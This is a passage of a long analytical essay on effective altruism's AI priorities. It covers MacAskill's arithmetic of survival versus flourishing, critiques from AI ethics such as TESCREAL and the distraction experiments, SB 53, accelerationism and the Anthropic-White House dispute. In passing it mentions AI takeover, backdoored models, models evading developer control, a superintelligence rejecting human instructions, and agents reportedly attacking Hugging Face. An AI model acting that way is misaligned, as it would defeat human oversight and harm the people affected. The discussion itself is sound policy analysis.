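| Chance of survival (S) | Value if humanity survives (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
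| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

MacAskill's arithmetic is correct, but the separate gains of 0.02 and 0.72 don't account for everything at stake. The future in his example falls 0.92 short of the best attainable, and the remaining 0.18 can be gained only by solving both problems. Survival adds little value in his calculation because the future that follows is assumed to be mediocre. If people had already made sure that any surviving civilisation would do as well as possible, removing the same 20 per cent risk would be worth 0.2, ten times as much as in his example. The ratio of 36 applies only when people solve equal fractions of the two problems. An increase of one percentage point in F is worth eight times as much as the same increase in S.

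The main objection is that nobody knows how to raise F. If a given increase in funding would solve 36 times as large a share of the survival problem as of the problem of raising F, work on the two is equally good before accounting for neglectedness. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark" of priority. Forethought's *Supplement*, which gives the formal version of the model, reaches the same conclusion. MacAskill replies that work on AI safety and pandemics looked hopeless a decade ago until people put effort into it. That is a reason to investigate how to raise F, but many other problems that looked hopeless turned out to be so.

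The 10 per cent figure is also open to doubt, though it need not describe a bleak world. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) describes Cockaigne, the medieval fantasy of a land where everyone stays young and has all the food they want. Medieval peasants would probably have taken today's rich countries for Cockaigne, yet those countries are far from perfect, and MacAskill thinks the utopias people imagine now may fall just as far short of what is possible. In later essays, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit. Someone who thinks a world without war, poverty or disease would already contain most of the value worth having will put F much higher. On the numbers in the table's fourth row, survival then matters more than twice as much as flourishing.

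MacAskill takes another argument for giving survival less weight from the economist Philip Trammell. If your work prevented extinction, you probably live in a world that came close to it, perhaps because its governments and companies couldn't cooperate. Such a world is less likely to make good use of its survival. One reader objected that the competition that makes AI dangerous has also produced much of humanity's progress, so narrowly saved worlds might turn out well. MacAskill accepted this account of history, with caveats, but doubted that we can learn much from it about a world with advanced AI.

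MacAskill concedes that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely, but Toby Ord was less sure. In a comment on MacAskill's later essay, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, Ord supposed that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of losing to AI and, if it survives, a 90 per cent chance of squandering nearly everything. That leaves a 1 per cent chance of a future close to the best. Eliminating either danger raises the chance to 10 per cent, but halving both raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent. With the less symmetrical numbers in the table's last row, eliminating the takeover risk raises the value of the future from 5 per cent to 50 per cent, and halving both shortfalls raises it to 41 per cent. MacAskill thinks halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

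### Power, digital minds and institutions

Alignment doesn't prevent a few people from seizing power with AI, and could even help them. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but an AI that reliably does what its owner wants might not refuse. MacAskill suggests getting developers to agree that their systems must obey the law, and auditing models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted. Both would be useful even if there were no chance of an AI takeover.

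MacAskill also wants people to work out what humans owe to AI systems. If some of them can suffer, a future full of them could be worse than extinction. He expects such minds to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one even within the solar system, because they could live in far more places and the sun emits about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Giving them rights might protect them, but a reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* pointed out that humans would then be a tiny minority and would effectively lose control. Another reader replied that a world of happy digital minds could still flourish. People who disagree about that can't agree on which policies raise F, although they can usually agree that extinction would be bad.

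MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a society in a good position to find its own way to a near-best future. He doesn't want anyone to choose that future now, partly because several utopian movements of the twentieth century did enormous harm. A viatopia would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful procedures for major decisions. He therefore lists democracy, the governance of space, and AI tools for reasoning and negotiation as subjects that need more work.

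However, expected value doesn't always favour such institutions. The usual case against autocracy is that the wrong person might end up in charge. But MacAskill wrote in the same discussion that if a future's value grows in proportion to its resources, a real chance of a near-best future could be worth more than a guarantee of an acceptable one. That would make the case against autocracy much weaker, at least outside the solar system. He said he felt "really torn" and that he shares the usual presumption in favour of liberal and decentralised societies. People who think fair institutions matter in themselves have a firmer reason to defend them than expected value.

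### MacAskill's plan for the movement

In October 2025 MacAskill applied these ideas to effective altruism itself, arguing in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement should take on the whole transition to a society with AGI while keeping its older causes. He offered this as an alternative to two other views. Some people who work on AI safety regarded effective altruism as a legacy movement that had done its job, and AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruist ones at universities. Other members wanted to go back to global health, animals and giving.

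He suggested that 30 per cent or more of its teaching should cover subjects outside global health, animals, pandemics and conventional AI safety, and that about 15 per cent of its people should work on them at first, rising to 30 per cent or more. He thought an extra person working on these subjects would generally do more good than an extra AI safety researcher, because AI safety already had training programmes and, at some employers, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares. Almost nobody was training people to work on, say, the legal rights of AIs.

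He also argued that a typical member of a university group is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028. If AI advances very quickly, that may be too late to help with alignment, but questions about power and rights will still need answers. He admitted that the new fields could not yet employ many people, and expected most of those interested to take other jobs first and switch later.

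Nick Laing replied on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that a movement can do a great deal of good without a stream of new ideas. He cited, among other examples, the $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and progress against factory farming. He worried about urging people to leave fields where they had spent years building skills and contacts. MacAskill answered that effective altruists are supposed to look for the most good they can do, and that the best use of their time was unlikely to stay the same through such a large change.

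A commenter called cb thought the new subjects deserved attention but would be harder to work on well, because there were few mentors and little feedback, and an early mistake could send a whole field in the wrong direction. The same commenter suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. Another commenter, RobertM, expected a superintelligence to take over the important decisions from humans, for good or ill. He thought work on democracy would therefore matter mainly if it helped to make the first superintelligence friendly. If he is right, most of the subjects on MacAskill's list would matter mainly as part of alignment work.

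Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who doesn't call himself an effective altruist, thought at least one of these problems probably couldn't be solved without a decades-long pause. People whose jobs and status depended on their solutions might then become overconfident and make a pause harder to achieve. MacAskill also favours slowing down, but thinks the first few months are the most valuable. He thinks going from six months to a year helps at least as much as going from one decade to two, and is much easier to arrange.

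Dai answered that success may require solving several problems at once. In an example based on his formula, people must solve four problems, and the chance of solving each is 50 per cent now, 75 per cent after ten years and 87.5 per cent after twenty. The chance of solving all four is 6 per cent now, 32 per cent after ten years and 59 per cent after twenty. The second decade adds half as much as the first to the chance of solving any one problem, but slightly more than the first to the chance of solving all four. A long pause is therefore worth more if a single failure would ruin the future than if partial success counts for something.

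### Attention to AI, money for global health

Members who work on older causes have a different complaint. A fundraiser with 12 years' experience in animal welfare recalled that effective altruism conferences had entire floors on animals five years earlier, and said that attendees were now lucky to find one panel. The comment was on *EA is underfunding animal advocacy*, which found that members and leaders wanted 18 to 24 per cent of the movement's resources to go to animals, while the actual share was about 7 per cent. Its author raises money for animal charities and admits to being biased. One of the surveys behind the estimate, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, had only 25 respondents.

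The movement's 2024 survey, the most recent, is much larger, with about 1,850 people answering the questions on priorities. As Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, around 70 per cent rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. On average, respondents would give 36.6 per cent of resources to helping people in the near term, 35 per cent to longtermist causes, which include more than AI, and 24.3 per cent to animals. (These averages and the 10 per cent for other causes add up to more than 100 because the organisers calculated each one separately.)

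Global health led clearly in 2015, and AI has since caught up. Ratings for animal welfare have also risen steadily. The most involved members lean further towards AI. They would give 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to people in the near term, whereas less involved members would give 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. Someone who joined to fight poverty may therefore find that the people organising events and writing essays care more about AI than the average member does.

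According to commenters on the animal funding post, global health was the only cause to receive a larger share of funding than surveyed members wanted, at more than twice that share, while AI received less. About two-thirds of the grants in the data came from Coefficient Giving, so the figures reflect the priorities of its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, more than those of ordinary members. GiveWell also attracts many donors who are not otherwise involved in effective altruism. Cummings (2026), in *GiveWell Channels Record $418 Million to Global Health Amid Federal Aid Retreat*, reports that GiveWell made grants to 69 organisations in 2025.

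These figures support Robinson's point that AI has not replaced global health as a recipient of money, but they don't rebut a complaint about careers and conference programmes. The balance may not last, either. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggested that AI and other longtermist causes were starting to crowd out funding for global health that year, though its 2025 figures were rough and later data changed some of its conclusions. Between 2022 and 2024, grants for global health fell by 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for longtermist causes and 23 per cent for animals.

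### Using AI against poverty

Some work belongs to both camps. MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as one cause among several, because it will change how people pursue most of the others. Development specialists could, for example, work out how to ensure the world's poorest people share in the wealth AI creates. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call covers both global health and AI.

Donors can judge health projects that use AI by the same standard as malaria nets. To match GiveWell's top charities, a diagnostic tool that costs $1 million to develop and run has to save about 180 to 290 lives. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing clinics with and without the tool. But such projects would do little to prevent a takeover by AI or by the people who own it, so a donor who funds them still has to decide how much to spend on reducing those risks.

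## The view that present harms should come first

Researchers in AI ethics often think effective altruists focus on the wrong dangers. AI has already done a good deal of harm, much of it to people who had little power. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm American hospitals used to help choose patients for extra care passed over many Black patients who were as ill as the white patients it picked. This happened because the algorithm used the expected cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs.

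The hospital algorithm was misaligned in the ordinary sense, and critics ask why few people call it an AI safety problem.

Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and later founded DAIR, a research institute. A month after FTX collapsed, she wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". On her account, the movement adds to the harms of AI as well as neglecting those that already exist.

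She and other critics make four claims that people often treat as one. They say that fear of extinction distracts from present harms, that the ideas behind it have a shameful history, that a small group has chosen AI's goals for everyone else, and that all this suits AI companies. Each claim could be true even if the others were false.

### The TESCREAL argument

The historical claim comes mainly from a 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They trace the ambition to build AGI to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their natural limits, and extropians, singularitarians and cosmists have similar hopes. Torres said at an event for the online magazine Truthdig that Bostrom alone has ties to several of these movements.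 Spelling out such ties for each person in the paper would have been unmanageable, so the two coined the acronym TESCREAL.

Gebru and Torres regard the pursuit of a superior artificial mind as part of a second wave of eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and they ranked people by supposed intelligence. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres claim in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They think the result is systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

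The history is real, but it can't show whether advanced AI is dangerous. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and AI ethics researchers rightly use their methods to measure discrimination. Whether an argument about superintelligence is sound likewise doesn't depend on who first made it. The history is also weak evidence about people's attitudes today. Globaia, which published a guide to the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views in question, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies. The acronym also puts Yudkowsky, who wants to ban superintelligence, in the same group as people trying to build it.

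Gebru's article described effective altruists as "overwhelmingly" white and male. Judging by the separate figures for race and sex in the movement's 2024 survey, white men made up between 44 and 69 per cent of respondents. That is a large share, but "overwhelmingly" overstates it, at least among those who responded.

A belief's origins matter more when people take it on trust. Few people can check the arguments about superintelligence themselves, so most rely on specialists. If the specialists have similar backgrounds and have all read the same writers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their backgrounds may also explain what they overlook. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) quotes a critic who says elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

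*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, develops this into a theory. It draws on the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West takes the white middle-class man to stand for all human beings. If she is right, people will see a harm as a catastrophe when it could affect such men and as mere "bias" when it mostly affects others. The paper quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that once everyone is extinct, all other issues "cease to even matter".

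Tegmark is right that extinction would be worse, and most of the people it killed would be neither white nor rich. But Silva gives a good example of a blind spot. Developers use filters and extra training to stop models producing toxic language, and several studies have found that these measures harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter may flag ordinary phrases in that dialect as abuse. A safety measure causes this harm, yet the researchers who found it framed it as an ethics problem.

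Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history. In their paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they write that engineers can use standard methods to test a system with a specific application, but can't properly test an undefined one such as AGI for safety. The makers of a program that looks for tumours can try it on thousands of scans and count its mistakes. Nobody can list everything a general system might do, so nobody knows what a fair sample of tests would look like. Responsible scaling policies only partly address this problem, because they test for particular dangers that somebody has already thought of.

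Gebru and Torres, who are among the harshest critics of effective altruism, want researchers to stop training more powerful general models and build systems for defined tasks instead. PauseAI and Yudkowsky, who are close to the movement and among those most afraid of AI, also want developers to stop training these models, though for different reasons. On this question, the two groups are closer to each other than either is to Anthropic, which trains such models.

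### Who chose the goal

In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao writes that people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up were "preaching from the same bible". In her account, both camps expected AGI, focused on the distant future, and claimed the moral authority to keep AGI's development in the hands of their own adherents. She describes effective altruism as the perfect ideology for Silicon Valley, where engineers talked about saving the world and walked past homeless people on the way to work.

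Hao says that the movement embraces capitalism and libertarianism, which describes some of its donors better than its members, who mostly lean left. Her claim that it is insular is better supported, since many adherents in Silicon Valley worked, lived and went out mainly with each other.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, makes a more philosophical case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that some long-term risks are serious, but they object to how longtermists reason about those risks. They argue that assuming AGI is certain to arrive leaves only the question of how to align it, and citizens lose the chance to ask whether they want it at all.

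This fairly describes the reasoning at some companies. Anthropic's case for taking part, for example, starts from the belief that powerful AI is coming anyway. But the description doesn't fit people who want to stop development, and it misreads the passage that Loi and colleagues quote from MacAskill and Moorhouse. They forecast only that life won't go on as usual unless current trends stop, and people can change those trends.

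Loi and colleagues also think expected value makes guesses seem more precise than they are, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is a matter of opinion, unlike a coin's measurable chance of landing heads. They argue that even a 1 per cent chance, multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people, will outweigh any present concern in such a calculation. They also suspect that longtermists favour dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes. A longer chain might begin with human rights violations that weaken democracy, which might then make countries less able to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and say that longtermists give it far less attention.

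Much of this is persuasive. The earlier estimates of what it costs to save a life through AI safety differ more than a millionfold, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. But nobody has measured the probability of the critics' own chain of causes either, so a government deciding whether to worry about it would have to make the same kind of guess. The case for AI safety also doesn't need an infinite future, as the comparison with malaria nets showed.

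Their complaint about rights is harder to answer. A hospital that gives a Black patient worse care because of her race has wronged her, and people who believe in rights don't think a benefit to someone else cancels the wrong. Expected value calculations usually include only the effect on her health. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism allows rights to limit what people may do in pursuit of the good, but it doesn't make preventing violations a goal in itself. Someone who values dignity or equal treatment for its own sake will therefore rank present harms higher than most effective altruists do, even if both calculate correctly.

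The charge about democracy also concerns access to lawmakers. AlgorithmWatch points to a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that the movement had access to an important office, but not that Katz changed anything Heinrich did. Many other interests also pay for access in Washington, though that does not make the practice democratic.

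Safety advocates as different as Carlsmith and PauseAI share the worry behind this complaint, so it is a stronger objection to the companies than to the wish to prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether it suits the companies

AlgorithmWatch thinks existential risk is a convenient worry for an AI company. If AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if AI kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Either way, the company can pay for safety research and look responsible without answering for what its products do now. By contrast, it could lose customers next year because of a rule against discriminatory hiring software. DAIR similarly accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of safety to "evade accountability".

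Faine Greenwood, a writer on drones, made this charge through satire in September 2026. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) imagines a country that ignores drones hitting passenger jets and pays young graduates to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people. The drone companies encourage this research and offer to form a cartel supervised by the same researchers. The satire depends on AI catastrophe being as absurd as dogs flying drones. However, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. That attack was far short of extinction, but nothing comparable has happened with dogs and drones.

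Whether the worry suits a company depends on what people want done about it. A grant for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, costs the company little and may improve its products. A treaty that stopped it from training new models could ruin it. Even Anthropic's short delays in late 2026 were expensive. The critics' suspicion therefore applies much more to Karnofsky's cheap safeguards than to PauseAI. A company's interest in a belief, like the belief's history, is a reason for outsiders to check the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the evidence supports the belief.

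### Testing the distraction claim

Critics' most common claim is that talk of future AI risks distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Effective obfuscation* quotes the writer Molly White, who thinks that talk of AGI turning everyone into paperclips makes it easy to distract people from badly paid hidden labour, algorithmic bias and the erosion of artists' rights.

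Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk draws the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each person to see five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

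The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true of these readers, their ratings of immediate harms should have dropped. The table gives the effects on those ratings, with P-values adjusted for testing many hypotheses at once.

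| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
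| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the adjusted P-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop didn't reappear in the larger third study. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from that study's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall in that sample was probably small.

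In the third study, participants also rated immediate harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. These findings suggest that talk of extinction is unlikely to distract the public from present harms.

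But reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study funders or lawmakers, whose choices matter most to the critics. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

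Hao reports that funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. This would support the distraction claim if the money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. But most of it came from donors whose other causes were pandemics, farm animals and malaria, so they probably wouldn't have given it to AI ethics instead.

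Researchers' time is easier to measure. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 (6.4 per cent). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total, though their share at the main technical conferences fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025. Together the two fields grew from about 5 per cent of all papers to about 12 per cent, so safety mostly expanded alongside ethics. Paper counts can't show whether ethics would have grown faster if safety hadn't attracted so many young researchers.

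The counts give stronger support to the complaint about scope. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that these results are partly due to the definitions, which normally put work on social bias under ethics. She therefore also checked all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

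Silva's most awkward finding for safety researchers is that so few of them published on catastrophe. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, were about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Some of this research appears in company reports, which she didn't count. But almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, training models to behave, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Much of this work deals with fairly ordinary misbehaviour, such as a chatbot producing text it should have refused to write. That is no more serious than a hospital algorithm denying care to sick people, so severity alone can't explain why only the chatbot's misbehaviour counts as a safety problem.

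### Which harms SB 53 covers

California's lawmakers adopted the safety community's priorities in SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, much like a responsible scaling policy. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

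*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a type the law lists.

| Harm | Within the definition? |
|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Yes |
| A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
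| Similarly unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | Yes |
| A model evading its developer's or user's control | Yes |
| Discrimination | No |
| Loss of privacy | No |
| Misinformation | No |
| Job losses | No |
| Poor pay and conditions for the workers who prepare training data | No |

The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise contrasts the law's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Even a large number of deaths might fall outside that focus. If a hospital algorithm led to 1,000 early deaths a year, spread across hundreds of hospitals, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and the algorithm would almost certainly be too small to count as a frontier model.

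A narrow law doesn't prove that lawmakers neglected everything else. In the same year, California's legislature passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also passed a bill to limit employers' use of automated systems in disciplining and dismissing workers, but the governor vetoed it as too broad. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. These examples don't rule out distraction elsewhere, but they show that both legislatures were considering present harms.

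SB 53 could still gradually shift research funding and jobs toward catastrophic risk, the kind of effect Silva fears. Developers build tests for the risks in their frameworks, and those tests influence which research gets funded and which researchers get hired. The law now requires large developers to have a framework for catastrophic risk but lets them leave out discrimination. Most companies' frameworks do leave it out, but Silva found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an ethics committee to review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale," and the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use. Lawmakers could require the same of all developers without removing any existing rules on weapons or loss of control.

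## The view that caution is the greater danger

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, think laws like SB 53 already go too far. They expect AI to cure diseases and make people much richer. They also argue that regulation shields the biggest companies from competition, and that if America slows down, China will take the lead. In September 2026 the Trump administration combined these arguments with attacks on effective altruism.

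### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started among pseudonymous writers on Twitter in 2022, and its name is a play on effective altruism. The best known of them was "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. Verdon wants civilisation to use ever more energy and spread through the universe. He and his allies draw on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of the origin of life to argue that the universe tends towards greater entropy and that life speeds this up. Even if their physics is right, it only describes what tends to happen, which need not be good.

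Most of the accelerationists' case doesn't depend on physics. They generally think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible. Even if they are wrong, they expect many AIs competing in a free market to keep one another in check better than a regulator could.

Marc Andreessen, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, brought similar ideas to a wider audience with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so any slowdown will lead to deaths. He calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been blocked "a form of murder". He lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considers hostile, although the groups concerned with them often criticise each other.

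In an essay a few months earlier, Andreessen compared the supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers got rich selling it illegally. He thinks the sincere campaigners for AI safety will likewise win the argument, but large companies will write the rules.

### Sacks's case against Anthropic

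Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of this. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces his criticism to a May 2025 podcast. On it, he said that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic was exaggerating them and that people should ask why.

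That October, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI couldn't threaten humanity. Sacks replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) explains that the two sides were also fighting over state laws. The White House had backed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI because it thought 50 sets of rules would cause chaos. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt" and endorsed SB 53 after Congress declined to pass the ban.

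Amodei responded by stressing his agreement with the administration, such as Anthropic's federal contracts and its support for Trump's AI plan (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). This didn't end the backlash. In November, Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a claim more about the movement's money than about regulation (Roytburg, 2025).

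By August 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a proposal for a body that would test AI models before release. It would be modelled on FINRA, which the American brokerage industry runs under government supervision. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He pointed out that regulators can take years to approve medicines and aircraft, and predicted that with a similar system for AI, "China's gonna win".

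In a clip that circulated in December, Sacks said his biggest worry about AI was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called that "a recipe for Frankenstein". Many effective altruists share this fear about alignment.

### The dispute over military use

Anthropic and the administration had also fallen out over how the government could use AI. Anthropic bans the use of its models for domestic surveillance and had refused requests from contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* reports that officials resented this as a "moral judgment" about police work. In some cases, Claude was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work through Amazon's government cloud, so contractors could not easily switch.

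In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract and designate the company a supply-chain risk unless it dropped its restrictions on military use. Anthropic refused to drop two of the restrictions, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human control. It said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that no law governed the use of AI in mass surveillance. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

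Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, a hostile account, argues that effective altruists were trying to set the rules for a government that already answers to the law. Elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight, but a company can refuse to sell something for a particular use without controlling the government, which can buy from someone else. The objection would be stronger if every supplier imposed the same restrictions.

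*Dossier* also calls Anthropic a hypocrite for taking money from Qatar's state investment fund and for weakening its responsible scaling policy just before the dispute. Anthropic may apply its principles unevenly, but the two restrictions could still be sensible. They also address MacAskill's worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a dictator's orders. Neither restriction slows AI development, so an accelerationist could support both.

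### How the argument became a government campaign

Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reports that two days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said. He also wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he called people who warn about AI "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and compared their warnings to those about climate change.

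The same week, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Hegseth has called effective altruism "defective altruism" and, as Forlini quotes him, accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military.

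By 24 September, a memo attacking the movement in more detail was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the movement's network. It also accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Three days later, news broke that Trump had invited Dario Amodei to a private dinner, which his critics had tried to prevent, according to Ya Libnan's *AI’s man of the moment* (2026).

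On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger is a hoax. The administration had been growing more cautious for months. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order and a national security memorandum from June that also aimed to speed up the adoption of AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Trump was reviving government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that his officials had mocked. The officials had also been pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety bills.

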